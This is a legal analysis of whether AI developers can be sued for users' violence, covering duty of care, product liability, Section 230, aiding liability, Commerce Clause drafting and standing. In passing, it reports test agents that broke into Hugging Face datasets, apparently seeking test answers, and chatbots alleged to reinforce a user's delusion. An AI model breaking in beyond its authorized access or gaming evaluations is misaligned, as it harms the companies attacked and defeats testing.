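When an attacker uses a chatbot, criminal intent is usually clear because a person chose to kill. The dispute is over whether the company behind the chatbot is also legally responsible. Victims have the same reason to sue the company as Jaylynn Dean had to sue Uber. The attacker is often dead or in prison and seldom has much money.

In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in San Francisco. Her son had killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that for months ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was part of a conspiracy against him. Since he is dead, no one is left to prosecute for the killing itself.

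Other suits followed mass shootings. One alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 attack at Florida State University, as Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* notes. In Canada, the family of a girl badly wounded in the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI that March. The province has since also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco, Bot Mutiny reports. The province says the company could have prevented the shooting by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

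Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over the university shooting. On 1 June he filed a civil suit that accuses the company of aiding "mass shooters" and of many other harms. The ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. OpenAI has called the shooting a tragedy but denies responsibility, and says it gave information to the police, according to News Times' *People are getting hurt OpenAI sued by Florida over alleged safety risks* (2026).

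By early December 2026, no appeals court had decided whether a chatbot's developer owes anything to the victim of a user's violence. Existing rulings concern other defendants, or users who harmed themselves, and they support different answers.

### Duty and the intervening crime

To win in negligence, a plaintiff must first show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. Generally, nobody has to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, but courts make an exception where the defendant has a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. In the best-known case, a student at the University of California told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her or her family, and he killed her in October 1969. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable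 care to protect the intended victim.

British Columbia's case depends on a similar idea. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI said that it had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over its content but had not told the police, because it had seen no credible plan for imminent violence. But a therapist is trained to judge danger and sees one patient at a time, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom type alarming things without meaning them. A duty to report all such users would send the police many innocent people's private conversations. A narrower duty to report accounts that staff have already reviewed and closed as dangerous would be easier to defend.

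Plaintiffs do not need to show a special relationship if the company itself created the danger. In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced each other to reach him, and one forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station blamed the teenagers, but the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station in 1975 because the contest could be expected to lead to reckless driving.

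Makers of violent entertainment have done better in court. In 1997 a fourteen-year-old boy shot and killed three classmates at a Kentucky high school. Their parents sued companies that had made video games, a film and websites he had seen. In 2002 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky and three other states, rejected every claim in *James v. Meow Media*. It held that the companies could not have foreseen that one boy among so many players and viewers would commit murder, and that his crime was in any case a superseding cause, an event that breaks the chain of causation between the companies' products and the deaths.

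A chatbot falls between these cases. A film is the same for every viewer, while ChatGPT can adapt its answer to what one person has just written. If a user states a plan to hurt somebody and the chatbot helps with it, the violence is no longer hard to foresee. The developer can still argue that the attacker would have found the same information with a search engine. That argument is serious when the chatbot only supplied facts, but much weaker in the Adams case, where the estate says the conversation itself reinforced the delusion.

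### A product or a service?

Plaintiffs would rather sue under strict liability, which requires a company that sells a defective product to pay for the harm the product causes, however careful the company was. In California, bystanders have also been able to sue under this rule since 1969, when the state's Supreme Court allowed a claim by people whose car had been hit by a defective one. A victim who never used the chatbot could rely on the same rule only if a chatbot is a product.

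Courts have traditionally not treated services and ideas as products. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to apply strict liability to a mushroom encyclopedia, although two readers who relied on it had become so ill that they needed liver transplants. The Sixth Circuit applied the same reasoning to the violent images in the Kentucky case. Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco, says the question is whether AI models are more like libraries or more like "active advisors or participants." Feldman told the Daily Journal, in *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, that a court will also weigh the alleged defect against how a fix would affect the product.

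Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida let most of her case proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed this distinction. It is easy to apply to a missing age check but harder to apply to a chatbot that agrees with everything a paranoid man tells it, because the agreement is both a design choice and the content of the conversation.

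### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has defeated many suits over violence linked to social media. It bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by somebody else. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit applied it to a suit by the daughter of a pastor, one of nine people murdered at a church in Charleston. She argued that Facebook's algorithms had helped to radicalise the killer, but the court held that this was still a complaint about publishing what other people had written.

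Section 230 probably protects chatbots much less. It covers only information that comes from someone else, and a company counts as a source if it is responsible even "in part" for creating the information. ChatGPT composes its answers. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection, although the Court did not decide the point. A developer's best counter-argument is that a model rearranges what people wrote in its training data or typed into the prompt. This argument has some force when a chatbot quotes a web page, but very little when the chatbot gives personal advice that nobody had written before.

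### Helping someone else's wrong

Victims can also argue that the developer aided the attacker. This claim avoids the rule that nobody has to protect strangers, but courts have made it hard to prove. On New Year's Day 2017, an ISIS gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that allows suits against anyone who aids an act of terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance." The companies knew that ISIS used their services, and their algorithms recommended its posts.

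The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). It held that aiding requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. It found that the companies had merely treated ISIS like any other user and had no link to this particular attack. But the Court also said that a plaintiff can show less knowledge when the help is more direct, and can rely on help that is less direct when the defendant clearly meant the crime to succeed.

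In March 2026 the Court took a similar approach to copyright in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had won $1 billion from Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were sharing music illegally. An appeals court threw out the damages but upheld the finding that Cox was liable for its customers' infringement. The Supreme Court reversed that finding. It held that a provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, and that continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough to show intent. A plaintiff can show intent by proving that the provider encouraged the infringement or tailored the service to it.

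*Cox* is about copyright and *Taamneh* about terrorism, so neither strictly controls a state-law suit over a shooting. Judges are still likely to follow their reasoning, which favors the developers of general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI did not design ChatGPT for murder. A plaintiff can argue that a chatbot which helps one man with one attack gives far more direct assistance than Twitter gave ISIS, but the chatbot's answers do not show that anyone at the company knew about the man. In Tumbler Ridge, some employees did know about an account, but they closed it, which weighs against a claim that they assisted the attack.

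Congress can set a lower standard for liability, as it did with the words "should have known" in the trafficking victims' law. No federal law holds AI developers to that standard when their systems hurt people.

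## Could Congress create a right to sue AI developers after Morrison?

Congress probably could create a right to sue AI developers if it wrote the law as a rule for companies that make and sell AI systems. A law that based liability only on violence would conflict with *Morrison*. Most of the important Commerce Clause rulings since 2000 favour Congress when it regulates a business.

### The commerce power since 2000

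Diane Monson and Angel Raich used cannabis on their doctors' advice, as California law allowed. Monson grew her own, and two caregivers grew Raich's and gave it to her for free. In August 2002, federal agents and county deputies came to Monson's home. The deputies concluded that she was obeying state law, but the federal agents destroyed her six plants. The two women argued that Congress had no power over cannabis that nobody had sold or taken across a state line.

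The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Justice Stevens, who had dissented in *Morrison*, wrote the majority opinion. He used a dictionary definition of economic activity, "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities," which covered growing six cannabis plants in a back garden. He also pointed out that Congress had built a national system for controlling drugs, and that home-grown cannabis could leak into the illegal market. Congress needed only a rational basis to think that an exception would undermine the system. Justice O'Connor, in dissent, called the definition "breathtaking" because much of what people do at home involves producing or consuming something.

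Lower courts still follow *Raich*, though it has many critics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Supreme Court Should Hear Case Seeking to Overturn Gonzales v. Raich* (2025) ranks it among the Court's worst decisions on federalism. In May 2025 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, rejected a challenge by Massachusetts cannabis businesses. The judges did not accept that changes in federal law and attitudes had made *Raich* void, according to Reed's *Marijuana Shops Lose Bid to Unwind Federal Cannabis Policy* (2025). That December the Supreme Court declined to hear the businesses' appeal, which needed the votes of four justices to be heard (JURIST, *US Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to federal marijuana laws*, 2025).

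In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), by contrast, five justices read the commerce power narrowly. The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty. The five justices thought the Commerce Clause did not allow this, because a person who has not bought insurance is not doing anything for Congress to regulate. The Court still upheld the penalty as a tax. A right to sue AI developers should not have this problem, since it would apply only to those who choose to build AI systems. Congress could probably even make developers carry liability insurance, if the duty applied only to companies already in the business.

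The federal hate-crime law of 2009 is the closest criminal counterpart to the 1994 remedy. *Overview of Federal Hate Crime Laws* (Berris, 2022) explains that prosecutors must prove a connection to interstate commerce when the attacker's motive was the victim's gender or sexual orientation. Congress can rely on the Thirteenth Amendment to punish racially motivated attacks, but courts have not extended that amendment to gender.

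Judges have accepted quite weak links to commerce under this law. In the Amazon warehouse case, the company closed part of the building for less than an hour to clean up blood, and its packages still went out on time. The trial judge threw out the guilty verdict because the link to commerce was too weak, but the Fourth Circuit restored it over a dissent. In Ohio, after members of a breakaway Amish group forcibly cut other Amish people's beards and hair in 2011, a trial judge let prosecutors base the link on hair clippers that had come from another state. An appeals court later overturned the hate-crime convictions for a different reason, a faulty jury instruction about motive.

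A jurisdictional element does not always work, though. One week after *Morrison*, the Supreme Court decided *Jones v. United States*, about a man who had thrown a petrol bomb into his cousin's house in Indiana. The federal arson law covered buildings used in commerce or in an activity affecting commerce. Prosecutors cited the house's mortgage, insurance policy and gas supply, all from out of state. The justices unanimously held that this was not enough, because the family used the house as a home and, on the prosecutors' reading, the law would cover almost every building in the country. Congress therefore has to name a connection to commerce that judges will accept as real.

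The most useful recent ruling concerns the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed as part of a defence bill at the start of 2021. The Act required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. The Center for Individual Rights' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment*, written for the law's opponents, says it affected more than 30 million domestic companies. A federal judge in Alabama struck the Act down in 2024. He reasoned that it regulated incorporation, that incorporation is not commerce, and that the Act had no jurisdictional element.

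In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit reversed him. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on the Act, according to Thomson Reuters' *Group urges Supreme Court to hear Corporate Transparency Act case* (2026). Judge Brasher (2025), in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, described a two-step test. If a law has no jurisdictional element, it must ordinarily be directed at economic activity. Congress must also have had a rational basis for concluding that the activity, added up across the country, substantially affects interstate commerce.

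The challengers made three arguments, and Brasher's answers to all of them would help the drafters of an AI law:

- **The Act regulated incorporation.** Brasher replied that it told companies what to do after they had incorporated, and that for-profit companies are commercial by nature.
- **It had no jurisdictional element.** Neither the Supreme Court nor the Eleventh Circuit had ever suggested that an economic regulation needs one, he wrote. *Lopez* and *Morrison* had needed one because those laws regulated conduct that was not economic.
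- **It regulated inactivity, as the insurance requirement had.** Brasher noted that Congress had exempted many dormant companies and non-profits, so the law applied to businesses already active in commerce.

MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the Court declined to hear two challenges to the Act in October 2026. The refusals are weak evidence of whether the justices agree with Brasher. MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot* reports that the government had urged them to reject the small-business group's case because a new rule exempting Americans might make it moot. A federal judge in Texas had also found the Act probably unconstitutional, so the question is less settled than one appeals ruling suggests.

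### Three ways to write the right

Suppose Congress is choosing among three clauses:

- **Clause A:** A company that sells an AI system, or operates one commercially, is liable for injuries the system causes.
- **Clause B:** Anyone who uses an AI system to commit a violent crime is liable to the victim.
- **Clause C:** The developer of an AI system is liable to the victim when somebody uses the system to commit a violent crime.

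None of them yet has a jurisdictional element. The table applies the four considerations from *Morrison* to each.

| | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|--|--|--|--|
| Is the regulated conduct economic? | Yes: selling or operating a product | No: violence | Yes, if the law regulates the developer's business; no, if it regulates the crime |
| Does it need a jurisdictional element? | Probably not | Yes | It would be unwise to leave one out |
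| What would findings add? | Support for a link that is already clear | Little | A good deal, if they are about the AI industry |
| How direct is the link to commerce? | Direct | As indirect as in 1994 | Direct for the developer, indirect for the attacker |
| Would it survive? | Very probably | Probably not as written | Probably, if Congress drafts it carefully |

**Clause A** regulates a business, so both the actors and their conduct are commercial. In *Lopez*, by contrast, Justice Kennedy wrote that "neither the actors nor their conduct has a commercial character," a line the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Morrison*. The reasoning that supports Clause A would still not allow Congress to write a national divorce law, because it depends on the defendant selling or operating something for money.

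It would allow Congress to take over much of product injury law, which has belonged mainly to the states. That is a serious political objection, but Congress has been making businesses pay for injuries under federal law for more than a century. In 1906 it made interstate railroads liable to their injured employees. The Supreme Court struck the law down in January 1908 because it also covered employees whose work had nothing to do with interstate trains. That April, Congress passed a new version limited to workers hurt while taking part in interstate commerce, and the Court unanimously upheld it in 1912. Railroad workers still sue under it. Supporters of the 1994 remedy tried the same kind of repair in 2000, but their bill never got out of committee.

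**Clause B** comes closest to the 1994 remedy because it also regulates violence and makes the attacker the defendant. In *Morrison* the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the states have always dealt with local violence "not directed at the instrumentalities, channels, or goods involved in interstate commerce." That reasoning still applies if the law covers violence that involved a chatbot instead of violence motivated by gender. Supporters could argue that every modern AI system is a product of interstate commerce, but so is almost every gun, and the Court still struck down the gun law in *Lopez*.

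Congress fixed that gun law in 1996 by adding a few words that require prosecutors to prove that the gun "has moved in" or otherwise affects interstate commerce, and federal appeals courts have upheld the new version. Congress could fix Clause B similarly by covering only attackers who used the AI system over the Internet, though this would exclude an attacker who ran a model on his own laptop. But even if courts upheld Clause B, it would help victims least, because the attacker is already liable under state law and seldom has the money to pay.

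**Clause C** is harder to classify. The defendant is a company selling a product, but a victim can sue only after someone else has committed a crime that may be entirely local. A court could describe the law as a rule about the AI business or as another federal law on violence, and that choice would largely decide the case.

### The gun makers' law

Congress has already limited manufacturers' liability for other people's crimes through the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over harm caused by criminal misuse of their products. One exception allows suits against a seller that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation led to the harm. The Act covers only guns and ammunition that have moved in interstate or foreign commerce.

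New York City was then suing gun makers for allegedly letting their products flow into the illegal market, and it argued that Congress had no power to block the suit. The Second Circuit disagreed in *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008). Congress had found that such suits threatened the gun industry, which was undisputedly interstate, and the law's definition of a covered gun included a jurisdictional element. Although the shootings were local, the law regulated companies' liability for them.

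In 2020, however, three judges of a Pennsylvania appeals court held that the 2005 Act exceeded the commerce power and intruded on the states' tort law. The parents of a thirteen-year-old boy had sued a pistol's manufacturer after his friend, thinking the pistol was unloaded, fired it and killed him in 2016. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the Act in 2025. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the Act to a suit by Mexico the same year, but did not discuss Congress's power to pass it.

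If Congress can decide that a gun maker does not have to pay for a shooting, it should be able to decide that an AI developer does. Its power under the Commerce Clause includes burdening businesses as well as protecting them. An opponent could reply that the 2005 Act for gun makers removed a threat to interstate commerce, while Clause C would create one to compensate victims of local crime. That difference may influence a judge who dislikes the law, but it would be strange if Congress could legislate on an industry's liability only in the industry's favour.

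The precedent suggests what evidence Congress should collect. In the New York case, the argument had one step, that lawsuits directly affected the gun industry. Supporters of Clause C could also argue in one step that liability changes how developers design, test and price the systems they sell across the country. If supporters relied instead on the hospital bills and lost work caused by AI-assisted violence, they would be repeating the argument that failed in *Morrison*.

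The wording of Clause C also matters, because it makes the developer liable for every violent crime in which somebody used its system, even if the developer did nothing wrong. Congress could instead require companies that supply AI systems to take reasonable precautions against their use in violence, and let victims sue when a failure to do so contributed to their injuries. The law would then regulate design and sale, and the crime would matter only as how the failure caused harm. The trafficking victims' law similarly bases liability on what a business did and should have known.

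### An unreleased model

OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and no customer was using them. A court could read "operates one commercially" in Clause A to cover only services that customers pay for, and Hugging Face would then have no claim. Congress could avoid the problem by writing "develops, tests, sells or operates."

The Constitution should allow Congress to create a right to sue AI developers even before their products are on sale. In Wickard v. Filburn and Gonzales v. Raich, the Supreme Court held that Congress could regulate growing wheat and cannabis, although Roscoe Filburn did not sell all his wheat and Diane Monson sold none of her cannabis. A company that spends heavily on chips and engineers to build a product is plainly engaged in economic activity before it sells the product. NFIB v. Sebelius, which concerned people who had not bought health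 insurance, is a poor objection because the company has already entered the market.

Congress has a second argument when a model attacks someone else's computer over the Internet. It can protect the instrumentalities of interstate commerce, and the things moving in that commerce, without showing that the attack substantially affected the economy. But this argument would not cover a university's experimental robot that injured a visitor while disconnected from any network. If the university had no plan to sell the robot, a federal claim would be doubtful.

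### A hobbyist's free model

Suppose an unpaid programmer trains a model at home and posts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. A stranger uses the model to plan an attack. The programmer has sold nothing, so Clause A would not apply. Could Congress extend the law to cover the programmer?

Under *Raich*, Congress probably could create a right to sue AI developers. The programmer produced and distributed something, and people who download a free model may not pay for a commercial one, just as Filburn grew wheat instead of buying it. A court would have to accept that a file is a commodity, and it probably would, because companies sell so much software. But the Court in *Raich* also relied on the risk of leaving a gap in a national system of drug control. Congress has no comparable system for AI, so a law that only created a right to sue would have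 weaker support.

A Supreme Court case on home distilling may affect this question. Federal law bans distilling spirits at home, even for personal use. In April 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that the ban exceeded Congress's powers. The government had defended it under the taxing power rather than the Commerce Clause, according to the Institute for Justice's *Vaccinated Home Distilling* (2026). The Sixth Circuit soon upheld the ban as a way to prevent tax evasion. On 19 October the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether the ban is constitutional, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court to decide legality of federal ban on distilling liquor* (2026).

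The effect on hobbyists' AI models depends on how broadly the Court rules. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks only about the taxing power, so a ruling confined to that question would leave *Raich* in place. The *Ream Cert Petition* (2026), filed for a man who wants to distil at home in Ohio, asks the Court to overrule *Raich* or at least exclude "local, noncommercial conduct" from the commerce power. In *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, Somin hopes the Court will eventually limit *Raich*, but thinks the government could meanwhile use it to defend the ban, because spirits are obviously commodities.

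Even a narrower *Raich* might not protect the programmer. Unlike a still in a shed, a file that anyone in the country can download is not local. Congress could rely on the upload, since the Internet is a channel of interstate commerce. It would have a much weaker case for regulating someone who trained a small model and handed it to a neighbour on a memory stick. Congress may prefer to exempt unpaid developers, and the Eleventh Circuit's ruling suggests that this would make the rest of the law look more like a regulation of business.

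### Harm within one state

If a law regulates an economic activity, Congress can add up the activity's effects across the country and does not have to show that each sale crossed a state line. The Supreme Court upheld a federal law against loan sharking on this basis in 1971, even though the loans could be entirely local. The same reasoning could apply if a company in San Francisco sold a chatbot to a man in Oakland who used it to plan an attack on his neighbour, although everyone involved is in California.

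Facts confined to a single state matter more when the law has a jurisdictional element, because the victim then has to satisfy its exact words. In 2007 the Tenth Circuit overturned a man's convictions for receiving and possessing child sexual abuse images because prosecutors had not proved that the images had crossed state lines, even though he had used the Internet. Congress changed the law the next year to cover anyone who uses "any means or facility of interstate or foreign commerce," so prosecutors can rely on the use of the Internet and do not have to trace the data. A victim suing a chatbot company would need the same wording, because they may not know which data centre produced an answer.

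### Why section 5 does not help

OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, so a law that relied on section 5 of the Fourteenth Amendment to make them liable would fail for the same reason the 1994 remedy did. A state licence or government contract would not normally make a developer a state actor.

The case for using section 5 to create a right to sue AI developers is weaker than the case Congress had in 1994. Congress then had evidence that police, prosecutors and judges treated women unfairly because of their sex. People hurt by AI systems do not share a characteristic like that, and a prosecutor who declines a case because nobody intended the harm is not denying the victims equal protection. Congress could use section 5 against a police department that used a biased AI system to decide whom to arrest. But victims of unconstitutional treatment by local officials can already sue under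 section 1983, and the company that built the system would usually still be a private defendant.

### A sample jurisdictional element

Clause A could probably do without a jurisdictional element, but including one would cost victims very little. It would also give a court a reason to uphold Clause C. Brasher noted that in the Eleventh Circuit an element of this kind protects a criminal law from a challenge to the whole statute, because judges can check the link to commerce case by case. The same reasoning should apply to a civil law. Congress could write:

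> A developer or deployer is liable under this section only if the injured person proves that:
>
> 1. the defendant developed, tested, sold or operated the AI system in the course of a business in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce;
> 2. the defendant made the system available through the Internet or another means or facility of interstate or foreign commerce; or
> 3. the system caused the injury by sending a communication through such a means or facility, or by gaining unauthorised access to a computer used in or affecting such commerce.

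Suzanne Adams's estate could satisfy the first part by showing that OpenAI sells ChatGPT across the country. Hugging Face could satisfy the first or the third. The Supreme Court reads the word "affecting" as a sign that Congress means to use its full commerce power, and reads "in commerce" more narrowly.

The element would exclude the neighbour with the memory stick and probably the university in the earlier example. It would also exclude a student whose home-built robot, running without a network connection, injured a friend in her garage. All three could still be liable under state law. The second part would cover the hobbyist who posted a free model, so Congress would have to add an exemption if it wanted to protect unpaid developers.

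Congress could also include the student by covering any AI system that ran on a computer made in another state. Courts have accepted that kind of link for guns. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that a felon's gun needed only to have crossed a state line at some time. But the student's laptop has as little to do with the injury as the gas supply had to do with the fire in Indiana. Covering such systems would add very few victims whose defendants could pay, and it would give opponents their best example of a law with no real limit.

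Congress should also put Clauses A and C in separate sections and state that each stays in force if a court strikes down the other. In 2000 the Court struck down the whole civil remedy, even for suits against state officials. A victim hurt directly by a company's product should not lose her claim because a court objects to liability for someone else's crime.

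## Which other constitutional limits apply to such suits?

Even if the Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to create a right to sue AI developers, that right would also have to satisfy the rules on standing, free speech and due process. These rules probably would not invalidate the whole law, but they would prevent some victims from suing and reduce what others could collect. The free speech and due process limits also bind the states.

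### An injury that has already happened

In *Linda R.S.*, the Supreme Court said that Congress can create legal rights whose violation gives a person standing. It sharply limited that idea in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021).

TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, sold a service that checked people's names against a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after seeing that the service had flagged him. Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of everyone in his position, under a federal law that requires credit-reporting companies to take reasonable care that their reports are accurate and lets consumers sue.

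The class had 8,185 members. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to outside businesses, and the Court held that these people had standing because their injury resembled defamation. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent those files to any business during the seven months in question. A jury had found that TransUnion broke the law, but the Court held, by five votes to four, that the 6,332 could not sue over the inaccurate files because a violation of the law is not in itself an actual injury.

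The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion might have sent out their files at any time. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver, arrives safely, and cannot claim damages for the risk she ran. A risk of future harm might support a court order, as Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action* explains, but it does not support damages unless it has caused a separate injury.

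Justice Thomas dissented, joined by the Court's three liberals. He argued that the violation of a private right had historically been enough to let a person sue. Justice Elena Kagan added that it was not speculative to expect a company that sells credit reports to sell one. She had a good point, since TransUnion had sent out more than a fifth of the files in seven months.

The ruling matters for people whose data an AI agent has accessed but nobody has misused. OpenAI's agents got into five customer datasets at Hugging Face. If one had contained names and addresses, the people listed would be in much the same position as the 6,332. Their best argument would be that the access itself was the injury, because privacy law has long treated prying as a wrong even if the intruder tells nobody. That argument should work for medical records or private messages, although a developer could reply that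 nobody pried if only software handled the files.

It would work badly for routine data. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit denied standing to people who objected to a company tracking how they used a website, because the company had collected nothing embarrassing, intimate or sensitive, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Popa v. PSP Group LLC*. The risk of later misuse doesn't help much either. Some appeals courts have let data breach victims sue because criminals who steal sensitive data usually mean to use it, but OpenAI's agents were apparently looking for test answers.

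OpenAI has already won one case because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) describes how two news organisations sued under a federal copyright law that forbids removing details such as an author's name from a work, and a New York judge dismissed their claims. Another judge in the same district later let The Intercept bring a similar claim, so it is hard to predict which plaintiffs will have standing.

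Congress could reduce the uncertainty by listing the injuries that qualify. Safe choices would be physical harm, property damage, the reasonable cost of responding to an attack, and unauthorised access to specified kinds of private information. People whose routine data was in a copied file would get nothing. Offering them a fixed $1,000 each would not help, because a federal court could not award the money unless they showed an injury.

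### Fear of a future catastrophe

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and advocate for AI safety, sued OpenAI in federal court in Hawaii in May 2025, representing himself. He wanted the judge to stop the company from offering its products in the state until it adopted comprehensive safety measures. He argued that AI threatened jobs, tourism, elections and the Hawaiian language.

That September, in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case for lack of standing. The judge pointed to words such as "could" and "may" in the complaint and found the alleged harms too speculative. The judge also found that Hunt had not shown the harms would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii, that his expertise did not give him a personal stake, and that an order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to sell similar systems there.

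The judge gave Hunt until 8 October to rewrite four of his five claims. The legal database Midpage lists no later history for *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). In *Hunt v. Federal Emergency Management Agency* (2026), his unrelated suit over a dredging project, the Ninth Circuit repeated that dismissals for lack of standing must be "without prejudice," so the plaintiff can still bring the claim in a court that can hear it.

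Congress could not fix this problem by offering damages for fear. Suppose a law required a developer to pay $1,000 to every resident of a state whom its model had exposed to a serious risk of mass death. In Hawaii, which has about 1.4 million residents, the developer would owe about $1.4 billion. But if the catastrophe had not happened, the residents would lack standing, like the woman who got home safely. If it did happen, the survivors would have standing, but the developer might be unable to pay them.

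A court order is a more realistic goal. The plaintiff must still face an imminent and personal threat, but Congress can relax the rules somewhat for people who already have something concrete at stake. Hunt had relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases in 2007. The judge distinguished that case because Congress had authorised the challenge. A law could similarly let a company that an AI agent had already attacked ask a judge to enforce safety rules on testing. Such an order would protect the company from further attacks without compensating it for the earlier one.

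A woman in San Francisco obtained such an order without any new statute. She sued OpenAI in state court in April 2026, saying her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. The judge said the account must stay blocked and OpenAI must give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A judge can act much more easily on her fear, which involved one man and one likely victim, than on Hunt's fears for a whole state.

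State courts can also hear suits that federal courts would dismiss for lack of standing, because the federal standing rule comes from Article III of the Constitution, which applies only to federal courts. In 2021 North Carolina's highest court held that its state constitution does not require a factual injury when the legislature has given someone a right to sue. Other states are stricter. A California appeals court ruled in 2022 that a job applicant who had suffered no real harm could not sue under the federal credit-reporting law in state court either, though another California panel has since taken a broader view of standing. LASST's argument about its employees' diverted time also depends on a California rule.

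Thomas warned in his *TransUnion* dissent that the company's victory might be "pyrrhic," because such cases could move to state court. Congress could encourage that by letting victims sue in either system and forbidding defendants to move state cases to federal court, as it did in the 1994 remedy. Victims would then have different rights depending on where they could sue, which is one of the problems a federal law is supposed to solve.

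### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

A developer's most ambitious defence is that the First Amendment protects whatever its model writes. Character Technologies made this argument when Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company quoted Justice Scalia's remark that the amendment is written in terms of "speech," not speakers. It also relied on the rights of listeners. In 1965, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law restricting mail that contained foreign communist propaganda, because Americans had a right to receive it regardless of the foreign authors' rights.

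Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that the alternative is worse, because the government could then decide what AI systems may tell people. Civil suits could also restrict what AI systems tell people. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* warns that developers facing broad liability would stop their models from giving some of the most useful answers.

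The opposing view is that a chatbot's output is not speech at all. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* draws on a 2021 article by Emily Bender and other researchers, who wrote that a language model strings words together according to probability, with no intent to communicate. This argument counters the claim that the chatbot is a speaker, but it is weaker against the claim about listeners, since a person can learn something from text produced without any intent to communicate.

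In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, the Free Speech Center reported. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage," which left the question open. Courthouse News quoted her as writing that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." The company had compared chatbots with other protected media without explaining which similarities mattered.

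Eric Goldman, a law professor, criticized Conway's ruling sharply in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025). He thought words strung together were obviously speech and the real question was who was speaking. Conway had distinguished defects in an app from ideas expressed in it. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects." Goldman rejected the distinction, arguing that nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He also wrote that the First Amendment rules out any mandatory online age check "until we hear otherwise," but a month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites.

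FIRE, a free-speech organisation, wanted a higher court to step in early. It warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early rulings about a new medium can become "defaults" for decades.

Garcia's case has settled, so the next ruling may come from one of the shooting cases. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University attack, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Miller (2026) expects the same First Amendment dispute in the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting (*US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*).

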